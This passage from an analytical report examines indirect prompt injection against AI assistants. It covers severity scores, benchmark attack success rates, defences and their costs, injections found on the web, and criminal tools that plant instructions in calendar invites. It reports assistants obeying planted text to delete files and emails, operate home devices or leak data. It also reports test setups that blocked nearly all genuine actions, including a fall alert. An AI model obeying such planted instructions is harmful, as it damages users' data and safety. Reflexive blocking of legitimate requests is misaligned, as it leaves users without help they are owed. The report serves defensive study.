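Tenable rated the flaw in Gemini's browsing tool "high" and the one involving search history "medium". Tenable did not explain in its advisories how it reached either rating, so its "high" may not mean the same as the "high" in the Gemini study.

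Google classified both findings as an "abuse risk", a label that describes the type of problem, not its severity. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Google has to fix a security vulnerability because it is a loophole, but an abuse risk is often part of how a feature works, so Google may add protections and keep the feature.

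Google later rated the browsing flaw's severity S2. The company's public guide to Google Issue Tracker, its bug-tracking system, distinguishes severity from priority. The guide defines priority levels from P0 (most urgent) to P4 but does not define S2, so nobody outside Google can convert the rating to the study's scale.

TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that Google's reward programme for AI flaws, launched in October 2025, sorts them into categories S1, S2 and A1 to A6. Google rated the browsing flaw S2 in June, before the programme existed, so that rating does not refer to the programme's S2 category.

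Google's new bug bounty programme gives some indication of which attacks it considers most serious. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for one that leaks sensitive data. OODA Loop reports that the top category covers "rogue actions", such as the earlier attack that used a calendar event to open smart shutters and turn off lights.

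The researchers rated the theft of emails as critical and the deletion of a calendar event as medium, while Google offers larger maximum rewards for changing data than for leaking it. However, Google's top category requires a clear security impact, and Google might decide that deleting one meeting has none. The maximum rewards also cover broad categories, so they show Google's general priorities better than the severity of a particular attack.

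The 2026 account of the notification attack has no formal severity rating. SecurityWeek's reporter describes the flaw as "critical". The Hacker News notes that SafeBreach lists no CVE number, which would identify the flaw in a public catalogue of software flaws. The missing number is not a sign that the flaw was minor. Google treated it as a high priority and fixed it on its own servers, whereas CVE numbers are most useful for software that people have to update themselves. The flaw is harder to track without a number, because security teams often use the catalogue to find and compare problems.

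### An estimate for the Drive deletion

Neither Rousseau nor the Gemini researchers scored the attack in which Comet moved a user's Google Drive files to the trash. The score below is this report's own estimate, based on the Gemini study's scale.

The operational impact depends on when the user notices. Google permanently deletes files after 30 days in the trash. Before then, the user can restore them, but may first have to separate the files Comet deleted from those they deleted themselves. That fits the definition of a moderate impact, which takes "some effort" to reverse. The impact would be minor if the user noticed at once and had only a few files to restore.

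An attack that moves files to the trash would be at least severe if nobody noticed for a month. This could happen with shared files in particular, because other people can still open a file after its owner has put it in the trash. A colleague who uses the file every day would have no reason to suspect a problem until it was permanently deleted. People with a work account may still be able to get the file back, because an administrator can recover files for up to 25 days after a user empties the trash, according to Google's *Recover deleted files and folders for Drive users*.

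The financial impact could range from nothing to the cost of redoing months of work. The safety and privacy ratings are probably negligible, since Straiker reports that the files went to the trash and not to the attacker.

The attack was about as easy as the calendar attacks. It required an ordinary computer, an email address and a politely worded message. The main difference is that the victim had to ask Comet to carry out the tasks in their inbox, which people probably do less often than they ask about their calendar. With 1 point for user interaction instead of 2, the average is

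(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 1) / 6 = 2.33,

which is "likely".

The overall risk of the Drive deletion is high if the impact is moderate or severe, and medium if the user can easily restore everything. High is the better single estimate because a user who asked for a tidy-up may take a while to notice the problem. That rating is higher than the one for deleting a meeting and the same as the one for locating a phone.

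### Easy does not mean likely to succeed

A weakness of all these scores is that "likelihood" measures how easy an attack is to attempt, not how often it works. An attack that succeeds once in 50 tries gets the same points as one that succeeds every time. The researchers call this part of their method "Likelihood/Practicality". "Practicality" is more accurate, and the car standard's term, "feasibility", would have been clearer still.

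The score also leaves out how many people are exposed and how many attackers are interested. The window attack is rated "very likely", but it cannot affect someone without connected windows or shutters. The scale does not distinguish the average user from someone with connected shutters and a hostile former partner, who faces a much greater risk.

Averaging can also hide a serious obstacle, because an attack fails if any necessary step fails, however easy the others are. Phishing, for example, received no points for user interaction because the victim would have to hand over their details, but it was still rated "likely" because everything else was easy.

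The people who scored the attacks had also designed them. They wrote that they hoped the paper would be a "wake-up call" for the industry, and compared it to the 2015 remote hack of a Jeep Cherokee that changed how carmakers thought about security. That hope gave them a reason to prefer high scores. But they published their scales and most of their reasoning, so readers can check the results, which they can't do with Tenable's or Google's assessments. The assessment would have been stronger if several outsiders had scored the attacks separately and the paper had reported how often they agreed.

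### Theoretical or practical?

Google's statement calls the attack techniques "theoretical", while the paper's title calls them "practical and dangerous". On their website, the researchers attribute the industry's doubts to earlier academic attacks, mostly on image classifiers, which did require inside access and expensive computers. Schneier on Security sides with the researchers, calling the study "really good research on practical attacks".

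The researchers have the better case, given their videos and Google's own high-priority effort to fix the problems. "Practical" does not mean reliable, though.

Some of the consequences are more fairly called theoretical, such as the photographs that raised the window attack's score from very high to critical. The medium score for the deleted meeting depends much less on possible later consequences, because the researchers rated the loss of the meeting itself.

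## Controlled experiments on how often such attacks succeed

The films of Gemini raising an apartment's shutters showed that the attack can work, but not how often. Researchers measure that with a benchmark, a fixed set of tests they can run on any model. They build imitation apps, such as a mailbox full of invented emails, and plant an attacker's text in one of them. They then give the assistant an ordinary request and check its tool calls to see whether it did what the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which it did.

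Controlled experiments don't delete anyone's real data, so researchers can run thousands of attempts. But the success rate depends on which attacks they wrote, what they asked the assistant to do and which safeguards they switched on. It also means little unless they report the share of genuine requests the assistant still completes.

### Seventeen decisions in a home

*PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment on whether models given video and sound from a home could tell a command from something that only resembled one. Two of the researchers acted out 19 scenes around a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. In some scenes, the television or a conversation between two people included words that sounded like a command. In another, a yoga pose looked like a fall.

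In 17 of the scenes, the model had to decide whether to carry out an action (such as switching off a light), block it or ask the user. Carrying out the action was correct in only three scenes: two with commands clearly meant for the assistant, and one with a real fall that called for an emergency alert.

The researchers tried nine arrangements, some with a single model and some with several that voted or divided up the work. When they should have done nothing, three arrangements never acted, five acted in one of the 14 scenes, and one acted in four. That last arrangement worked from automatic transcripts of the speech, which contained errors. But eight of the nine carried out none of the three actions that the scenes called for, the ninth carried out only one, and all nine missed the fall.

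Most of these arrangements blocked the genuine commands outright. Three, built on a smaller model that processes sound directly, asked the user instead. When the researchers ran one of the three five times, its decision changed between runs in 16 of the 17 scenes, so its questions seem to reflect inconsistency more than caution.

A program that blocked everything would be right in 14 of the 17 scenes, or 82%. No arrangement beat that score, and the only one that matched it blocked all 17 actions, including the alert for the fall. The researchers sensibly report wrong actions and completed requests separately.

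They also compare the models with simple detectors that respond to a wake word, a body posture or a written keyword. The researchers worked out how such detectors would respond, without running any, and concluded that they would have acted in all 17 scenes, including the 14 where nothing should have happened. This result follows from their choice of scenes, because every scene contained a cue that would set off a detector.

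They calculate that picking the better of the detectors and a vision model in each case would give 94% accuracy, and suggest combining the two. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because it assumes choosing with hindsight, which would give 100% even for a pair of rules where one always acts and the other never does.

The error rates are also very uncertain because there were so few scenes. A model that wrongly acted in 19% of such scenes would still have about a one in 20 chance of getting through 14 of them without a mistake. Only three scenes presented something on a screen or television as a command, and the researchers did not test text arriving through an email or calendar. The experiment provides better evidence that a model can look safe by doing almost nothing than it does about how often a prompt injection would succeed in a home.

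In the UC Santa Cruz tests on robots and drones, the misleading text was on physical signs. These machines read whatever comes into view, so the attack does not require a user to ask a question. But the attacker has to put a sign where the camera will see it, which takes much more effort than sending an invitation, and the sign affects only machines that pass it.

### Tampering with the user's own task

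Most benchmarks for email and other apps have planted an instruction to do something unrelated to the user's request. In 2024, InjecAgent tested such attacks on single tool calls, and AgentDojo tested them on tasks with several steps. Together they included deletions and smart locks, but their original results are for models that companies have since replaced.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, tests attacks that change the outcome of the task the user requested. In one case, the user asks the assistant to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence puts the refund at $1,074.99. An assistant that pays the higher sum has used the correct tool for the requested task but entered the wrong amount.

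The researchers count planted text as an attack, however it is worded, if it tries to influence a decision that the text's author has no authority to make. That definition also covers the polite email in Rousseau's test of Comet.

The benchmark has 90 cases, set in a company's office apps, an open-source software project and an online marketplace. For each case, the researchers prepared up to three versions of each of six kinds of attack. One kind gives the assistant a new goal. The others misstate a rule, the consequences of an action, the available options, the meaning of a figure or the current state of affairs. The researchers also prepared one attack per case that combined several of these kinds. They ran all 1,433 attacks once on each of five models.

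Without defences, attacks succeeded 17% of the time on average, ranging from 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23% for DeepSeek V3.1. Attacks using false rules succeeded most often, at 21%. Attacks that set a new goal, the kind closest to those in earlier benchmarks, succeeded 15% of the time.

Few of the cases involve deleting anything. Six concern who gets included in a meeting, two corrupt a document, and two destroy or block legitimate content in the software project. The researchers give no separate success rate for these. The closest figure is 15.5%, the success rate across 52 cases in which the harm came from a changed command, such as one with the wrong recipient, amount or access level, rather than from misleading text the assistant wrote. In the office apps, which most resemble a personal mailbox and calendar, the overall success rate was 14.8%.

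The researchers paired each attack with a user request that leads the assistant to the attacker's text, so these rates assume that the user happens to make such a request.

The researchers also tested several defences, with very different costs.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
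| Removing text that a model identifies as an injection | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| Restricting tool calls with a policy written for the task | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

The policy made little difference because these attacks use tools that the task requires. CaMeL, which keeps outside text away from the model that plans the task, stopped nearly all the attacks but also kept the assistant from doing most of its work. This drop in completed work is far larger than the roughly 25 percentage points that Peters-Gill and colleagues measured for their version.

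In Amazon's cases, the assistant often had to read a document to learn an amount or a recipient, but CaMeL accepts such details only from trusted fields. The researchers wrote the rules that CaMeL enforced, and different rules might have let more tasks through. An assistant that finishes 13% of its tasks also has few opportunities to get them wrong, so the 1.3% may again partly reflect the "always block" effect.

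Removing suspicious text offered the best balance. It cut the success rate of attacks that set a new goal to 2.4%, but false claims about the current state of affairs, which read like ordinary data, still succeeded 12.1% of the time. The researchers did not test the classifier behind Google's fix for the notification attack. If it has the same weakness, a plausible false statement would be more likely to get past it than an order.

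### The companies' own tests

In August 2025, Anthropic began a trial of a browser extension that lets Claude act on websites. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes Anthropic's own tests, which included 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. In one, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer made Claude delete the user's emails without asking for confirmation. This makes Rousseau's account of Comet more believable, because Anthropic found that an email could have much the same effect on its own product.

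The overall success rate was 23.6% before Anthropic added new defences and 11.2% afterwards, when the deletion email no longer worked. Willison (2025) considered even 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate". Anthropic ran these tests with Claude in a mode that let it act without asking for approval, a mode the company did not recommend to users.

Success rates have since fallen a long way. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack from the initial test succeeded against Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, so the company replaced that test with stronger attacks from professional testers. Without extra safeguards, 3.8% of the attacks that reached Opus 5 succeeded. Anthropic then added software that screens web content and checks each action against the user's request. With these safeguards, the rate was zero for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and 0.3% for Fable 5, and the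 few successful attacks did little harm.

Today's success rates of zero could quickly go out of date if attacks improve, as an older model's results show. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an automated attacker combining known techniques succeeded 1.4% of the time against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. When the company tested Opus 4.5 on the newer attacks, with the best safeguards from that same month, the rate was 16.7%. The stronger attacks probably explain most of this twelvefold increase, although Anthropic had also changed some of the model's settings.

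Anthropic's extension now takes actions without the user's approval if a classifier labels them safe, although users can turn this off. Users who leave it on may have no chance to stop an attack that the classifier misses.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections from an automated attacker, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used the same kind of attacker to train the model, so this result may overstate how well it resists unfamiliar attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that the predecessor's rate measures attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use.

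A harder, outside test used 1,810 attacks supplied by the security company Gray Swan, whose aims included destroying and stealing data. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Opus 5 in a Gray Swan test. OpenAI and Anthropic may have used different attacks or safeguards, so these figures are not enough to tell whose model is safer.

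OpenAI also tested dots, its always-on agents, which can handle incoming email without being asked, so an attack could be zero-click, requiring no action from the user. In each of 100 trials, OpenAI sent a dot 500 simulated emails, about a third of them attacks. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. The attacks were meant to obtain private information, forward mail or divert payments, so the test offers only indirect evidence about deletion.

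Human testers found weaknesses, but OpenAI reports that the attacks were often hard to reproduce. They typically required considerable preparation, it says, and either a very permissive request from the user or advanced techniques.

Google's two posts on Gemini's defences give no comparable rates, so the most detailed public figures are for other products, even though researchers attacked Gemini most often.

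Even a very low success rate doesn't measure how much damage a successful attack does. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes how outside researchers used instructions hidden in an email to take over accounts on several platforms through the extension. Chu also found no benchmarks up to April 2026 that tested attacks building up over several sessions. Yair's planting of a false memory in Gemini might be one such attack.

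### A hundred invitations

Invitations cost nothing to send, which is why a 1% chance per attempt can matter: over 100 independent attempts it becomes 63%. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

OpenAI's result for GPT-6 Astra implies a success rate of 0.21% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and would need about 330 attempts for an even chance.

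The published results suggest that real attempts are far from independent. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached that level after eight.

The Amazon benchmark has the same pattern on a smaller scale. A single attack that set a new goal succeeded in 14.8% of cases. Trying three raised this to 24.8%, below the 38% expected if the attempts were independent. Three attempts drawn from the other five kinds of attack brought a larger gain, from 17.3% to 33.3%, but this was still below the 43% expected from independent attempts.

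The likely reason is that an average doesn't show how risk differs between situations. A 1% average could mean that every user faces a 1% risk from each invitation, in which case 63% of them would fall victim within 100 attempts. It could also mean that one user in 100 has a setup that fails every time and the other 99 are safe, in which case the attacker would succeed against 1% of users after either one attempt or 100. Real systems presumably fall somewhere in between.

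The calculation also treats every invitation as a separate attempt. But when a user asks about their week, the assistant may load dozens of invitations into its context at once, so 100 invitations could amount to only a few attempts. They would also fill the calendar with strange events that the user would almost certainly notice.

An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula suggests, as Yair did when Gemini rejected his first technique. But when OpenAI let its automated attacker revise emails using feedback on how a dot had responded, all 2,638 attempts failed.

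An attacker with their own account on the same assistant can also try hundreds of versions in private and send the victim only the one that works. Nassi and colleagues developed their attacks on their own accounts, so a limit on repeated invitations would not have stopped them. That one version might still fail on the victim's account, where the calendar and conversation are different, but a weakness that appears consistently is the most likely to carry over. A determined former partner may therefore need only one invitation, even against an assistant that resists 99% of attacks.

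## Evidence of attacks outside the laboratory

Researchers and security companies looking for real attacks reported in 2026 that thousands of web pages contained instructions aimed at AI systems, and that criminals were selling tools that put such instructions into calendar invitations. None of their reports identifies a person whose data an assistant deleted, whose location it disclosed or whose appliances it operated on a stranger's instructions. Most of the reports date from March to July, so they do not rule out a case in the autumn.

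### Statements about the Gemini attacks

When the calendar attacks became public in August 2025, Google's Andy Wen said the company had fixed the problem before anyone could exploit it, according to Daily Security Review. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that there was no evidence of anyone using the notification attack on real victims. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* attributes the same finding to the researchers, though SafeBreach does not discuss real-world use in its own post.

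SafeBreach could not have known much about attacks outside the laboratory, because it has no access to other people's conversations with Gemini. Google has those records, but neither article describes Google searching them. Wen's statement is also hard to prove, because the calendar attacks worked on the public version of Gemini when the researchers reported them in February 2025, and Google did not confirm its fixes until late June. He may well be right, since few people knew about the flaw in those four months, but someone else could have found it.

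### Fifteen thousand injections on the web

The public web is the easiest place to look for real injections, because anyone can download an archive of it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses collected in October 2025 by Common Crawl, a free web archive. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about the subject. They also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. They confirmed 15,387 injections in total.

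Only 12,075 of these came from the 1.2 billion addresses. They were on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million addresses. The rest came from Censys and Shodan, where the researchers had searched specifically for suspicious phrases, so those results can't be used to estimate how common injections are.

Most of the injections were near copies, and 54 templates covered 95% of them. The most common template tells a model to return random numbers. In 78% of cases, the text was part of the website operator's own content, not something a visitor or customer had added. Much of this is a dispute between website owners and the companies whose software collects their pages, and it has little in common with attacks in which a stranger sends someone a malicious calendar invitation.

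Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by aim. The shares add up to more than 100% because some injections had several aims.

| Aim | Injections | Share | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 58% | Produce nonsense instead of an answer |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | 27% | Do not reuse this profile or article |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | 20% | Include a particular word in a form |
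| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% | Drop the current task and do another |
| Improving a reputation | 1,521 | 10% | Write only a positive review |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% | Reveal confidential instructions |

Very few of these injections resemble the attacks on assistants. Thirteen were meant to extract data, nine of them targeting the system prompt and four targeting other secrets. Another 157, which the study counted under disruption, contained destructive commands, such as deleting database tables. These could seriously damage a company's server, but they do not target a user's calendar. No category in the study covers locations or household devices. Far more injections were meant to protect personal information (2,141) than to steal it.

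The researchers then tested whether such text works. They chose 100 different injections and gave 13 models four versions of each page, ranging from plain text to the full response from the web server. In each of the 5,200 trials, they asked the model to summarise the page. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 trials (1.6%).

Small models reading plain text followed injections most often, at an average rate of 8%, though individual models may have had higher rates. Converting a page to plain text removes the formatting that shows an instruction was hidden from human readers, which probably explains why models followed more injections in that format. Models followed only 0.2% of the injections in full server responses. But about a quarter of those trials ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model, so some of the apparent resistance was failure to finish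 the task.

These rates are weak evidence of how often a calendar attack would succeed. The models had no tools, so a successful injection could change a summary but not delete anything. Also, most of the web authors were not trying to control a personal assistant. Benchmarks with attacks written for that purpose provide better evidence.

### Attempts to destroy data

Google's own study of Common Crawl, published in April 2026, found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, notices telling AI systems to stay away and instructions meant to improve summaries of a page. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and several websites contained instructions meant to make an assistant delete all the files on its user's computer.

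Google considered the deletion attempts unlikely to work. Most of the malicious text seemed to come from individual website owners who were experimenting or joking, and Google saw little use of the more advanced methods for stealing data that researchers had published in 2025. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the counts, so the rise could amount to very few pages.

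Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, had concluded in March that attackers were "actively" using injections as weapons. It classified 14.2% of the aims in its monitoring data as data destruction. The comparable figure in Khodayari and colleagues' study is about 1%, probably in part because their total includes thousands of copyright notices and bot traps. Unit 42 does not say how many injections its percentages are based on.

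Unit 42 also rates severity by the author's intent, regardless of whether the text could work. One of its "critical" examples is a web page that contains an instruction for AI systems to stop collecting its data and a command to wipe the machine they run on. This looks more like a website owner's trap for scrapers than a criminal's attack on the public, although an assistant with enough access could still do damage by obeying it.

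Some of the other cases Unit 42 reported are plainly fraudulent. A page selling "military glasses" contained 24 hidden attempts to get an AI ad checker to approve it. Other pages were designed to make assistants send money or buy running shoes. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of the advertising attack working on a checker in real use.

Two other security companies reported similar finds. Forcepoint identified ten injections on live websites, with aims that included fraud, data destruction and the theft of access keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Zscaler found two campaigns. One used fake software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* explains that the attackers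 had raised their sites' search rankings to make agents more likely to find them. This is stronger evidence of serious criminal intent than a joke hidden on a personal website, but the attackers wanted money and do not appear to have targeted calendars or smart home devices.

### What a search of the web misses

The Common Crawl web archive does not collect private calendars, inboxes or phone notifications, where the attacks on assistants arrive. It also omits most social media. A website can show an injection only to visiting AI agents and send the archive a harmless page.

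Khodayari and colleagues also acknowledge that searching for known phrases could have missed injections that were indirect, disguised or not in English. Their method would probably have missed the polite email in Rousseau's test of Comet and the ordinary-sounding instructions in Miggo's calendar invitation, even if someone had posted them on a public page.

Victims may not report an attack because they don't recognise it. They may blame their own memory for a missed appointment, or the wiring for lights that go out. To confirm an attack, even a suspicious user would need a record of the assistant's tool calls and would have to connect those calls to something a stranger had written.

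A simple calculation shows how much the lack of reported victims can prove. Suppose that each successful attack had a 5% chance of becoming public, independently of the others. If there had been ten successful attacks, the chance that none became public would be

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

If each successful attack had a 5% chance of being reported, the chance of seeing no reports after 100 attacks would be 0.6%. The 5% is only an assumption, but with any similar figure, the lack of reports is much stronger evidence against hundreds of victims than against a handful. A former partner or a boss would attack one person, who might never find out, so the lack of reports is weakest as evidence against attacks by people with personal motives.

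### Calendar invitations for sale

Criminals have also started to show interest in the private channels. In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described tools that generate emails, PDFs, web pages and calendar invitations containing instructions for AI assistants. The tools were on sale in closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month.

The invitation tool disguises the instructions as a meeting agenda. In Proofpoint's example, the event appeared on the recipient's calendar before they had accepted it, as in the Gemini study. It contained instructions for an assistant to upload financial data to the attacker and then delete the instructions. If the deletion worked, the victim would lose the best clue to what had happened. In the Gemini tests, the attacker's odd invitation stayed on the calendar.

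This is the closest known link between the demonstrations and real crime, but it is not an attack. Proofpoint, which sells email security, describes the techniques as "still experimental" and does not identify a buyer or a victim. It also doubts that an assistant would read the instructions in one of the sample PDFs. Sellers on criminal forums have a reason to exaggerate what their products can do.

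Proofpoint suggests that most criminals have not switched to attacking AI systems because deceiving people still works so well. This plausibly explains the lack of known victims, and it implies that the attacks could spread if ordinary phishing became less profitable. It is less relevant to stalkers, who do not choose crimes for profit. A ready-made tool could help a stalker who lacks technical skill, but the examples Proofpoint published are all designed to steal files, passwords or business data, and none reveals a location or operates a device.

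### Demonstrations recorded as incidents

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about harm from AI. Someone searching it for real cases could get the wrong impression, because it covers both incidents and hazards. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, such as an injury, damage to property or a violation of human rights. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

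By these definitions, the notification attack was a hazard, because a researcher demonstrated it and nobody is known to have been harmed by it. But the OECD's entry, *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android*, records it as an incident, on the grounds that the flaw "could directly lead to significant harms" and that researchers had exploited it in demonstrations. The first reason describes a hazard, and the demonstrations do not make it an incident.

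The monitor treated the calendar attacks in the same way. The OECD's *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* (2025) justifies the label on the grounds that the harm was "realized or at least demonstrated". Opening an apartment's shutters in a planned test shows that harm is possible, but it does not harm the residents.

Language models assign these labels. One model discards unrelated news, and a larger one classifies each remaining event from a summary. The models then repeat the process for the individual articles, and the event receives the most common label among them. A dramatic headline about hijacked homes could therefore affect the label. The OECD warns that it does not verify the information and that the entries do not represent its official views. Both entries are useful records of the research, but counting them as incidents would add two cases of harm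 with no known victim.

### More assistants with more access

Even if nobody has been harmed so far, the number of possible targets is growing. Personal agents with wide access to people's accounts, such as OpenAI's always-on dots, arrived in autumn 2026.

More companies' assistants will soon be able to do what Gemini does on Android phones in the European Union. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give rivals equal access to the relevant functions under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. About 60% of smartphone users in the EU have an Android phone, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

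The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 functions, several of which matter for these attacks:

- **Data:** With the user's permission, assistants will be able to carry out tasks in apps such as Gmail, Google Calendar and Drive.
- **Location:** They will be able to use location signals from the phone's sensors, which can be far more precise than a network address.
- **Devices:** Google Home is not among the Google apps named in the decision. But assistants will be able to operate apps by imitating the user's actions on a virtual screen, which might include a smart home app.

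The assistant works on a virtual screen in the background while the user does something else, so the user may not see what it is doing. Assistants will also be able to make suggestions based on messages and other content before the user asks for anything, so an injection in a message could reach the model even if the victim has asked nothing.

The Commission relies partly on consent, since users will choose which assistants can access which functions. They can limit their exposure this way, but their choice would not stop an injection once they had granted access. In the Gemini attacks, the users had already allowed the assistant to manage their calendar and their home.

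As a stronger safeguard, Google may restrict five of the functions, including the three in the list above, to assistants that Google and independent third parties certify as meeting privacy and security standards. The five do not include access to the live microphone, camera and screen, although users must still consent to that access. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) notes that certification gives Google back some of the discretion that the Commission's April draft had removed. Google has relevant experience because it spent more than a year repairing such flaws in Gemini, but it also has a commercial interest in keeping rivals out.

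Google must publish draft certification terms by 1 February 2027 and open most of the functions by 1 August 2027, so the decision cannot have caused any attacks yet. Its effect on security will depend largely on whether the terms require assistants to resist prompt injection. Users who replace Gemini with a well-defended rival may be no worse off, and an attack written for Gemini might fail against the rival. But if a user gives several assistants access to the same calendar, an attacker needs to fool only the least secure one.
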